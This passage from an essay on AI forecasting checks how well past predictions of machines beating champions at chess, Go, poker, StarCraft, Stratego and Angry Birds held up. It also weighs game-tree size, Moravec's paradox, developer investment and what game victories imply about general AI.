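| Perfect information | Chess: 3 years early, exact, 1 year late. Go: 1 year early, 8 years late | Chess: 30 and 3 years early; 3, 14 and 17 years late. Go: 5, 8, 19 and 81 years late |
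| Hidden information | Empty | Poker: right in 2007, about right in 2016, late in 2022. Bridge: early |
| Real-time video games | Atari: three one-year forecasts, all correct | StarCraft II: early. Atari: one early, one disputed |
| Physics-based | Empty | Angry Birds: early |

Two cells in the grid are empty, and a third contains only the Atari forecasts, which barely qualify because they were about scores rather than beating the best players. Nobody in the grid used a trend to forecast a champion's defeat in any game other than chess or Go. One likely reason is that extrapolation needs years of comparable results, and poker has no equivalent of Elo ratings that covers both people and programs.

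The types also overlap. StarCraft II has hidden information and runs in real time. In the thesis *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) counts backgammon as an imperfect-information game because dice decide which moves are legal. Bowling and colleagues group it with chess as a perfect-information game.

The bridge forecast came from David Levy, who claimed in 1989 that existing technology was enough to build a world-champion program based on brute-force search. Five years later, Allis rated the best bridge programs as amateurs at most and reported that exhaustive search had worked only on special cases. Levy also predicted in 1989 that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 2014, but this happened 17 years earlier, in 1997. He therefore overestimated machines at bridge, a hidden-information game, and underestimated them at chess, a perfect-information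 game. This is some evidence that the type of game matters, though his bridge claim was about what somebody *could* build and had no date.

Chess and Go fill most of the grid, but all the chess forecasts except Russell and Norvig's, from 1995, are older than every Go forecast. Every Go forecast came more than 25 years after Simon's ten-year deadline had passed. Any difference between the two sets of errors could therefore come from the game, the decade, or what people had learned from earlier failures.

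Comparing the typical size of the errors gives a rough idea of how much the game matters and how much the method does:

| Median error, in years | Extrapolation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 14 |
| Go | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Forecasters who relied on judgement missed by almost the same amount in both games, and in each game those who extended a trend came closer. These figures exclude two correct judgements, the 1997 date for chess that Levy remembers giving and the forecast for Go that Feng-hsiung Hsu made in 2007. Including them lowers the median errors for judgement to 8.5 and 8 years, which are still very close.

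This favours method over type of game, but only slightly. The table contains 14 forecasts, three of them Levy's, and all the extrapolations were made in the 11 years before the match. If we count only judgements from the same period, their median errors fall to 3 years for chess and 6.5 for Go, and the advantage of extrapolation shrinks to two years in each game. One more bad extrapolation about Go would reverse its advantage there.

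All four judgements about Go were late, compared with three of the five about chess, so the direction of the errors looks more like an effect of the game. But a split this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in four even if the game made no difference.

Chess forecasts also varied widely among people looking at the same programs. In 1994, three years before Deep Blue won, Allis reported that some people thought computers would need decades to beat the world champion. Others expected it to happen before 2000, a view for which he cited a 1983 work by van den Herik. The type of game can't explain this disagreement, because everyone was forecasting the same game.

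Go forecasts varied less in direction, ranging from one year early to 81 years late, with Hsu's about right. The forecasts in the grid start in 1994, so they can't show whether people were too hopeful about Go in the same period as they were too hopeful about chess. The most useful addition would be a dated forecast from the 1980s that expected a Go champion to lose before 2000, because it would suggest that the period caused the optimism about both games.

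The 2016 survey is better evidence about the type of game, because the same population answered at the same time in the same way. Its respondents' forecasts were about right for poker and too early for StarCraft and Angry Birds. They may have underestimated how hard it is for a program to act continuously or to predict moving objects. But with so few milestones, differences in developers' effort could produce the same pattern.

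### Game-tree size as a predictor

Even if type explains little about the errors, forecasters might still be able to predict which games AI will master first. A natural measure of difficulty is the size of the *game tree*, which branches at every move into all the legal replies. Allis estimated it by raising the average number of legal moves to the power of the average number of turns in a game. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on each turn and a game lasts about 80 turns, counting both players, which gives 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³. In Go the figures are 250 moves and 150 turns, which give about 10³⁶⁰.

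The sizes below are from Hsu's survey of two-player games.

| Game | Game-tree size | Deciding result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10³¹ | 1994: Chinook takes the title after champion Marion Tinsley withdraws, ill |
| Othello | 10⁵⁸ | August 1997: Logistello beats the champion 6–0 |
| Chess | 10¹²³ | May 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov |
| Shogi | 10²²⁶ | May 2017: Ponanza beats the holder of the Meijin title |
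| Go | 10³⁶⁰ | March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |

A *rank correlation* compares two orderings. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here the orderings by size and by date differ by one place for every game except checkers. The squared differences add up to 4, so the standard formula gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

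The dates are debatable, but the correlation is fairly stable. Allis held that Othello programs had played at the champion's level since 1980, when one called The Moor won a game against the reigning champion. Using 1980 for Othello leaves the correlation at 0.8. Dating Go from AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie, which came just after Ponanza's match, raises it to 0.9. With only five games, 8 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so one this high would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

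Tree size is much worse at predicting *when* a game will fall. Suppose a forecaster in 1997 assumed that each extra power of ten in tree size would take the same amount of time. Chess has 92 more powers of ten than checkers and fell three years later, so Go, with another 237, should fall in about 2005. But if the forecaster compares chess with Othello, which fell in 1980, the 65 powers of ten between them took 17 years, so Go should fall in 2059. Go fell in 2016, 11 years after the first date and 43 years before the second, and the forecaster could not have known from tree size which comparison to use.

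Tree size doesn't predict how long programs take to improve, either. AI Impacts (2020) estimated that programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play in both checkers and Go, although Go's game tree is more than 10^300 times larger. Chess took around 50 years.

Size seems more relevant to solving games than to beating people at them. Van den Herik and colleagues concluded that the size of the game tree matters more than the number of possible positions for solving a game. But among the seven games on the specialists' lists for 2000 and 2010 that researchers have solved, the rank correlation between tree size and solution date is about zero (−0.07). Go-moku has a tree of 10⁷⁰, and Allis solved it in August 1992, by his own account (Hsu gives 1995). Checkers has a smaller tree, 10³¹, but researchers didn't solve it until 2007.

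Go-moku was easier because a line of five stones wins at once. A player who threatens to complete one forces a particular reply, so a program can follow a chain of threats and ignore nearly all of the game tree. Tree size may still help identify games that are out of reach, since by 2015 nobody had solved any game on Hsu's list whose tree was larger than 10⁷⁰.

Allis did better by asking how well programs already played and what was holding them back. In his 1994 thesis, he judged that Othello programs were already better than the best people, and that backgammon and Scrabble programs were close to champion level. He was unsure whether a program would beat the chess champion within ten years. He expected people to stay ahead at Go and bridge for at least a decade, "if not for much longer". Programs overtook the best people at Othello, chess and Go in the order he expected.

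Allis put Go last because he thought deep search could not make up for missing knowledge of patterns. A beginner who had played a few hundred games could beat the best programs, because people learned from experience and the programs did not. This was a good diagnosis, since AlphaGo succeeded largely by learning. The same chapter describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that had reached nearly world-champion level by playing 1.5 million games against itself. Allis had identified both the obstacle and a program that overcame it in another game, but his forecast for Go was still no more precise than "at least" ten years.

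### The order that survey respondents expected

Machine-learning researchers did much worse at predicting the order of milestones. Scott Alexander, writing in Asterisk, found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents to the 2022 survey expected AI to reach milestones and the order in which it did. They had expected the Angry Birds milestone to come first, but AI still hadn't reached it when he scored the list.

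The correlation is low partly because the respondents distinguished so little between tasks. Of the 32 dates in Alexander's list, 16 are 2027, including those for folding laundry, assembling any Lego set, matching the best students at the Putnam mathematics competition, and writing a song that sounds like Taylor Swift's. The nine milestones that Alexander counted as met by 2023 had a median forecast of 2027, the same as the 23 he counted as unmet. Alexander also scored the forecasts less than a year after the survey, when most of the order was still unknown, so the correlation may change as AI reaches more of the milestones.

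The 2016 respondents distinguished between tasks, but they put one important pair in the wrong order. By Alexander's dates, they expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best people in about 2021 and to match the best Putnam entrants in 2051. A model reached the Putnam standard in 2025, while no robot yet folds laundry as well as the best people.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, described this kind of reversal in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement was very hard, perhaps impossible. People now call this *Moravec's paradox*.

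I. J. Good made a similar point in 1962, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Good suggested that the hard part would be making a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, even one "totally unable to play draughts". Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. Good concluded that once somebody had built the lizard, building a baby would mostly be a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more.

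Good and Simon both got the order of difficulty right but predicted dates that were far too early. Good saw which part would be hard, yet the same passage gives 1978 as the date. In 1960, Simon guessed that people would keep rough physical work longest, which now looks right, but he also expected machines to be capable of everything within twenty years.

Moravec's explanation was also evolutionary. In a passage reprinted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on a billion years of experience in sensing and moving. He argued that abstract thought, which is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, seems hard because people are bad at it, whereas they are all so good at seeing and walking that these seem easy.

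This can't be the whole explanation. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that doing the skill better must also have helped animals survive and reproduce. He thinks evolution could improve the brain's design and the way it learns, but couldn't have written the skills themselves into the genome, because the genome holds well under a gigabyte and the connections in a brain would take about 100 terabytes to record.

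Erdil also argues that people misjudge the order because they tend to rate a task as hard if the best performers are far better than the average person. Natural selection has made nearly everyone good at controlling their muscles, so the differences between people are small and the skill looks easy. The best mathematicians are vastly better than the average person, so mathematics looks hard. If he is right, a wide gap between average and best performers after equal training suggests that machines will master a task relatively early.

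Erdil used this idea to predict that the abstract parts of mathematics and science would come early, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill and large parts of senior management, and that the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later. So far the Putnam result, METR's software trend and the state of household robots all fit this prediction. But he made it in December 2024, when progress in mathematics and software was already easy to see, and two years is a short time in which to test it.

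### Whether the paradox was picked after the fact

AI as Normal Technology objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks and measures of how hard each is for people and for machines. The usual examples are far from a fair sample, because researchers lose interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and avoid tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices.

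Leaving those out can create a strong pattern where none exists. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for machines. Across all 100, difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. But if the first two groups are left out, all 50 remaining tasks fit the paradox.

The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* attributes the same mistake to people remembering the surprising cases and forgetting the obvious ones. It concludes that the true correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines is close to zero, and that the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, goes too far.

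One reply to the post suggests that the range of difficulty for humans, from easy to very difficult, is tiny compared with the range of possible difficulty. At any moment most tasks would then be either trivial or impossible for machines, and machines would pass through the human range quickly. Games don't support this very well. Programs took about 50 years to cross the human range in chess, and AI Impacts estimates that StarCraft programs took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level.

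These objections work better against the popular version of the paradox than against Moravec's own claim, which was only about perception and movement. Even for those abilities, the paradox is a poor forecasting rule. People used to cite computer vision as an example, until progress in about 2012 meant it no longer fit. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that most of the ideas behind that progress already existed when Moravec published his book.

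The 2016 survey's fixed list of milestones is a fairer test than a collection of memorable cases. Three of its milestones are plainly physical: folding laundry, assembling any Lego set and winning a 5-kilometre race. The forecasts for the race and the laundry have now proved wrong in opposite directions.

### Running and housework in 2026

In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human record. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) gives the previous year's winning time for robots as 2 hours 40 minutes. At the 2026 pace, 5 kilometres takes just under 12 minutes, which is faster than any person has run it. If this run meets the survey's milestone, the 2016 forecast of 2026 was right to the year, and the 2022 forecast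 of 2032 was six years too late.

The winner steered itself, though most of the robots in the race did not. One robot fell at the start and another ran into a barrier. Still, running is a form of movement, and machines improved at it faster than researchers had expected as recently as 2022. Somebody who relied on Moravec's paradox would probably also have underestimated their progress.

Progress on housework has been slower. In September 2026, the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not seen before (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole job. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. But even at 56%, a robot would finish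 three such chores in a row less than one time in five, assuming its failures are independent.

Other home robots are at a similar stage. The hands of 1X's robot NEO can sense touch and control their grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Companies had only just begun taking pre-orders for machines that promise to do laundry and tidy up when Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, described one priced at $1,688. For laundry, the wait since the 2016 survey is already nearly twice what respondents predicted. (John McCarthy's forecast from 1978, that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away", is still safe.)

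How much this matters for general AI depends on the definition. Grace and colleagues' definition covers *every* task, so their date depends on whichever task AI masters last, which could easily be a physical one. If general AI means only intellectual work, a robot's inability to make a bed doesn't delay it. Two forecasters could agree about the pace of progress in mathematics, software and robotics, and give dates many years apart because only one of them includes physical tasks.

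## Allowing for how much developers invested

The wait for a milestone consists of the time until somebody commits enough people and hardware to have a real chance, plus the time from then until a program succeeds. Two forecasters can therefore agree about how hard a task is and still give very different dates, because they expect serious work on it to start at different times.

Suppose a serious effort has a 5% chance of starting each year and, once started, a 40% chance of succeeding each year. If an event has the same chance *p* every year, the average wait for it is 1/*p* years. So the average wait is 1/0.05 = 20 years for the effort to start and another 1/0.4 = 2.5 years for it to succeed, or 22.5 years in all.

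| | Before an effort starts | Once an effort has started |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 22.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Chance of success within 5 years | 13% | 92% |
| Chance of success within 10 years | 32% | 99% |

Two forecasters who agree on how hard the task is can reasonably expect very different waits. One who knows of no serious effort should expect to wait about 22 years, while one who has just learned that a rich company has put a team on the problem should expect to wait two or three.

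A sensible forecast can therefore look foolish afterwards. If an effort starts within a year and succeeds two years later, the wait is three years instead of 22, an error ratio of about 0.13. But with these numbers, a win within three years has only a 5% chance, so forecasters who are surprised this way in game after game have probably underestimated how often efforts start.

A *conditional forecast* avoids the problem by stating the effort it assumes. For example, a forecaster might predict when a program would beat the Go champion if 15 people with 1,000 processors started today. If nobody makes that effort, the forecast is void rather than wrong. The condition has to be specific, or the forecaster can always say later that the effort was too small. Simon's chess forecast had no such condition, so it still counts as wrong despite his later excuse about effort.

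Two of the opinions about Go that Brundage collected came close to a good conditional forecast. Some game-AI specialists thought a concerted effort could speed up progress, but they didn't say when it would succeed. Michael Bowling gave a date without attaching a condition to it.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue began in 1985 as ChipTest, a project at Carnegie Mellon, where Feng-hsiung Hsu was a doctoral student. In 1989 Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell joined IBM to build a machine that could beat the world champion. The core team stayed small while the hardware grew. The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips, and it examined 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996.

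The second wait was therefore 12 years if the serious effort began at the university, or eight if it began at IBM. An effort with a 40% yearly chance of success has less than a 3% chance of taking eight years or longer, so 40% was probably much too high for chess in 1989. The model is useful only if the forecaster chooses the yearly chance of success for the particular game.

IBM's investment probably brought the milestone forward by nine years at most. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on a computer that examined only 8 million positions a second. Ken Thompson's forecast of 2011 was 14 years later than Deep Blue's win, but only five years later than Deep Fritz's. Nothing suggests that Thompson deliberately excluded projects like IBM's, but a forecaster who did exclude them in 1980 could have predicted 2011 without misjudging chess as badly as the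 14-year error suggests.

### Brundage's argument about AlphaGo

Small teams wrote the Go programs before AlphaGo. Brundage puts DeepMind's team at 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two at Facebook, whose program was also improving quickly. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 graphics processors (GPUs) and 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs). Facebook's largest version used 64 GPUs, and Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs.

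He argues that AlphaGo looks less like a break with earlier progress once this difference is taken into account. His main evidence is DeepMind's own test of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware:

1. The lightest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs. It may have been no stronger than the newest Zen.
2. Adding hardware raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. A player with an 800-point advantage should score about 99%.
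3. The usual comparison therefore sets a small team on modest hardware against a large team on a huge cluster. Brundage would track the best performance at each level of resources separately.

DeepMind also had a large collection of human games to train the system on and specialists in computer Go to design it. Brundage concludes that people should be slightly less impressed by how fast the advance came, though he still considers it a major achievement.

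The argument is incomplete because hardware helps only if a program can make good use of it, and nobody had run Crazy Stone or the newest Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. If those programs would have gained much less from such a cluster than AlphaGo did, then AlphaGo's method deserves part of the credit that Brundage gives to its hardware. He also reports that AlphaGo's neural networks beat every existing program even without searching ahead, which is hard to explain by a larger search.

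Even so, Brundage identifies a real weakness in the trend forecasts for Go. A line through Zen's ranks shows how fast small teams were improving their programs, and anyone who extends it assumes that small teams will remain the only ones working on the problem. He thinks forecasters could have expected some improvement above the line from new people, data and hardware. David Levy says he made the same omission in his forecast of 2035.

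### Poker, StarCraft and Stratego

University groups that had worked on poker for years built the programs that beat professionals. At Carnegie Mellon, Libratus won less than two years after Claudico lost. Anyone following the field could see that the effort had started, so the only uncertainty was how long it would take to succeed. That may be one reason why the few dated forecasts about beating poker professionals were roughly right in 2007 and 2016, although forecasters also had a long series of matches to learn from.

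Developers made small efforts at StarCraft before a large one. Churchill (2016), in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, dates the first contest between StarCraft programs to 2010. In 2019, DeepMind made a serious attempt at StarCraft II with AlphaStar, which still fell short of the best players. Lack of effort therefore doesn't easily explain why the survey's StarCraft forecast was too early.

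Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces, is a clearer case of large investment not being enough. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepMind's DeepNash as the first program to play Stratego at human-expert level. But in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write that efforts that cost millions of dollars in training had failed to match the top players, while their own program cost a few thousand.

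That program, Ataraxos, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. It trained on 16 GPUs for a week, and a second network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces trained on four GPUs for four days, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). Together, that is only about 3,000 GPU-hours. Ataraxos played 163 million practice games, and DeepNash played roughly 34 times as many.

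A large effort had ended the first wait for Stratego by 2022, but a better method ended the second. Anyone who measured effort only in dollars would have expected DeepMind to reach the milestone first. The model's first stage should therefore include the number of capable groups trying different methods as well as the largest budget.

### Angry Birds

As far as anyone can tell, no large developer has seriously attempted Angry Birds, but academics have worked on it since 2012 through an annual contest called AIBIRDS. The contest's goal is a program that plays new levels at least as well as the best people (Renz 2015, *AIBIRDS*).

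The Leader, an Australian newspaper, reported that the 16 contestants in the first contest, held in Sydney, had five weeks to build their programs. Dengji Zhao, who was playing for the first time, scored 565,000 points and beat the best program by 35,000. Jochen Renz, the organiser, said afterwards, "This was probably the last chance for humans to win."

Nobody seems to have published the contest's budget, but it was plainly small by DeepMind's standards. The organisers gave entrants free software for recognising objects and aiming shots. Stephenson, Renz and colleagues report in *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018) that the entries ran on computers with 4 GB of memory, which the organisers doubled that year because one deep-learning program needed more. Wolter, Haase and Kirsch report in *AI Birds* (2023) that BamBirds, the program that dominated the contest, came largely from student projects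 and theses at the University of Bamberg.

Renz's optimism looked reasonable for several years. After each contest, people attending the conference played against the best programs. Half of them did better than the best program in 2013, a third did in 2014, and only about an eighth did in 2015 and 2016. The share had halved twice in three years, and at that rate only one person in 45 would have done better than the best program by about 2020. Survey respondents in 2016 expected programs to beat the best players in 2019, which was close to the trend, though conference visitors are easier to beat than the world's best players.

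In 2017 the organisers made the levels much harder, and 44 of the 45 people beat every program. The best person scored 178,290 points and the best program 73,540. Some of the new levels required a first shot that made sense only as preparation for the second, and no program solved an apparently simple example. The programs had not become worse at the older kind of level, and because the test changed, the results from before and after 2017 don't form one trend.

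Expectations then fell slowly. Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *AI meets Angry Birds*, still asked whether AI would overtake people that year. In 2021 *Hi-Phy*, a paper about a related set of physics puzzles, reported that no program had yet outperformed people in the contest's challenge matches. The blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the organisers' website as saying that no deep-learning program had reached a semi-final. By 2023 Wolter and colleagues were pessimistic about getting close to human performance soon.

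The latest published contest results appear to be from 2021, when the winner was a copy of Bamberg's 2019 program with one setting changed to make it explore more. No program seems to have beaten the best players by December 2026. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) has the last direct comparison between people and general models, which were tested without special training for the game. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared about 41% of the levels, while non-experts cleared about 65%. Current models are several generations newer, so they may do considerably better.

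It is hard to say whether a large effort would have succeeded at Angry Birds. Entrants play the real game through a web browser, and a single level can take two or three minutes, which limits how much a program can practice. One deep-learning program, DQ-Birds, had only about 115,000 recorded situations to learn from, whereas the Stratego program Ataraxos played 163 million whole games. But a rich laboratory could build a fast copy of Angry Birds and generate far more practice, much as the Stratego team built a simulator that makes millions of moves a second.

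Wolter and colleagues think the obstacle is deeper, because current programs pass information through a fixed series of steps and can't go back to revise their interpretation of a level. A fast copy of the game would also have to match the real one closely, since tiny differences in a shot can change how a whole structure falls. Entrants who simulated the physics often had this problem.

The unmet Angry Birds milestone is weak evidence that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic, because the survey asked only when a leading laboratory could feasibly reach it, and none seems to have tried. A strict scorer should treat that forecast as untested rather than too early. StarCraft is then the survey's clearest case of a game forecast that was too early, which is too little evidence to show that researchers were generally too optimistic about games.

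### Whether companies choose games that are ready to fall

Companies don't choose games at random, which is a serious problem for the two-part model. If they pick games they expect to win soon, quick success after an investment partly reflects their choice of game.

Suppose half of unbeaten games are ripe, so that a serious effort has a 60% chance of success each year, and the other half are unripe, with a 5% chance. If companies invest only in the ripe games, their efforts will succeed after 1.7 years on average. Someone who assumed that an effort on an unripe game would succeed as quickly would underestimate the average time by about 18 years.

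Go fits this account fairly well. Brundage suggests that the AlphaGo project may have made sense only around the time DeepMind undertook it, because the same algorithms probably would not have produced a superhuman program on hardware from 10 or 20 years earlier. Neural networks were already improving Facebook's Go program and Zen before AlphaGo's first win became public. Similarly, IBM hired Hsu and Campbell only after their chess machine, Deep Thought, had beaten a grandmaster.

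But companies don't always choose games their programs can master. DeepMind picked StarCraft and Stratego, and its programs fell short of the best players at each. A game's fame also affects the choice, since beating the world chess champion brings more publicity than winning at awari. Companies' record may also look better than it was, because they have little reason to announce projects they abandoned.

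When a company with a strong technical team starts work on a game, outsiders can reasonably expect an earlier win, partly because the company may know something they don't. But because companies choose which games to work on and when, outsiders can't conclude that the same money would have worked ten years earlier, or that it would work on a game the company had passed over.

### The two waits for general AI

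Forecasts of general AI no longer need to allow for a wait before developers invest heavily. Several companies now spend billions of dollars a year trying to build it, far more than anyone has spent on a game. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, cost about $10 million, and described it as the largest AI experiment up to that time.

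This makes one kind of surprise less likely. AlphaGo had roughly ten times as many people as Facebook's Go program, and an equally large jump in general AI would now require somebody to outspend the leading companies by a similar factor. Carey put the most that a company could spend on a single experiment at about $20 billion, and the most that the US government could spend at about $200 billion, or 1% of national income. An experiment that cost $10 million could still grow 2,000-fold before reaching his limit for companies, but one that cost $2 billion could grow only tenfold. His limits date from 2018 and the companies have grown since, but the room for further increases is still much smaller than it was for Go. (Effort could also rise without more spending if AI systems took over a large part of the research.)

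Nobody knows how long the second wait will be. The game efforts ranged from less than two years between Claudico and Libratus to 12 years for Deep Blue, and AlphaStar never beat the best StarCraft players. These efforts are also a doubtful guide to general AI. Companies may have chosen Go because success was close, whereas general AI would be so valuable that they have reason to pursue it even if success is a long way off.

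Money spent on general AI doesn't immediately produce skill at everything. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested general models on 100 games. The best model's median score was about 12, on a scale where the median person scores 100. The leading models did no better on games that needed little coordination, so slow reactions don't fully explain the low scores. Those models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how far current models still have to go.

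Years of effort without success can be evidence of a long wait, but only under certain assumptions. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of success is equally likely to be 40% or 4%. The expected wait is then about 14 years. If five years pass without success, the 40% chance becomes much less likely to be the true one, and the expected remaining wait rises to about 23 years.

That calculation assumes that the chance of success stays the same each year, which describes chess poorly. Deep Thought's loss to Kasparov in 1989 did not make a win in 1997 less likely, because the machines kept getting stronger. General models are improving quickly too, so the number of years already spent on general AI is a poor guide to the number remaining. A forecaster would do better to estimate how the yearly chance of success changes as the models improve.

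Forecasters who want to learn from the Go errors should first check how much investment their date for general AI assumes. If the date leaves out spending already under way, they should move it earlier. If it already includes that spending, moving it earlier because DeepMind surprised the Go specialists would count the same investment twice.

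## Judging what a victory at a game showed about general ability

A forecaster who has allowed for DeepMind's investment still has to decide what AlphaGo's win was evidence of. People who cite game victories in arguments about general AI can mean any of these claims, and they often slide from one to another:

- *The program is generally able.* To test this, give the same program a different kind of task without changing it.
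- *The method is general.* To test this, apply the method to a new task and count what its developers have to add.
- *The field is moving fast.* This needs a comparison with earlier progress, because a single win supplies only one date.

### Chess as the key to intelligence

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes Shannon's reasons for choosing the game. Its moves and goal are sharply defined, and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Shannon also noted that people generally believe chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

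The early AI researchers in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's history, as Muehlhauser quotes it, believed that certain great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. This was a claim about method, and it did not require the chess program itself to do anything except play chess. Feigenbaum and McCorduck acknowledge that there was evidence against it at the time, since many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

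Chess research didn't produce those principles. Programs won tournaments by searching huge numbers of positions very fast, but Ensmenger argues that this technique drew researchers away from ideas that would have been more useful elsewhere, and that computer chess yielded little fundamental theory. John McCarthy made a similar complaint in 1997, writing that if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, they would have some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

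### Hofstadter's prediction

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and be "just as temperamental as people". If invited to play, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a system and see it as a whole, and that a program with this ability would not stay confined to one game. He called the prediction a speculation and said his opinions might change.

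Hofstadter's prediction has no date, but it implies that general AI will arrive no later than an unbeatable chess program. A belief like this can turn a good forecast about a game into a bad one about general AI. Someone in 1990 who accepted both Hofstadter's view and Kurzweil's extrapolation of chess ratings would have expected general AI by about 1998.

Deep Blue proved Hofstadter's prediction about computer chess wrong. The computer scientist Ernest Davis already considered it "thoroughly disproved" after the 1996 match, even though Deep Blue lost. In his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis points out that the program could beat almost anyone but could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working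 out where the machine was weak. Davis allowed for the possibility that Kasparov would later lose, and argued that a reasoner who can think abstractly would still be far more adaptable than one who can't. That may well be true, but Kasparov's defeat a year later removed the evidence for it from chess.

Hofstadter had changed his mind by February 1996. "I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Herbert Simon, interviewed for the same article, said he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. Shannon had described these two reactions 46 years earlier. Simon also gave a reason for his failed forecast. He had expected computers to catch up with people through selectivity, meaning a sense of where to look, and had not understood that they would do it by brute force.

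Many commentators thought Deep Blue was not intelligent because it used brute force. The AI researcher Drew McDermott disagreed with that reason. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he argued that any explanation of intelligence, including a grandmaster's, will break it down into small steps that look as blind as brute-force search. He thought Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was narrow. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

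### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the habit of treating every improvement in a program as progress along a continuous path to AI. He called this the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get slightly closer, but it will never reach the moon by climbing taller trees.

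*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that make AI forecasts overconfident. The first is to see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area and assume that the whole field is much further along. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps toward general AI are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. She writes that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

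Mitchell also blames the words people use about programs. She quotes David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, as saying that "AlphaGo thought it would win" only late in one game. The program had calculated an estimate of its chances. Words such as "thought" and "learned" encourage people to believe that the program has general ability, because a person who has learned something can usually apply it elsewhere.

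The first-step fallacy is a good reason to doubt an inference, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false, because some first steps do lead to more general systems. Hardly anything in Deep Blue went into later general systems, whereas today's leading models still rely on GPT-3's basic approach of learning to predict huge amounts of text. A reader who dismissed all of Mitchell's examples in 2021 would have been right about Deep Blue and largely wrong about GPT-3. That reader could already have seen that GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of task without retraining, while Deep Blue could do only one.

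### From Go to chess and shogi

DeepMind provided an unusually clean test of whether a game-playing method is general. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with four steps:

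1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
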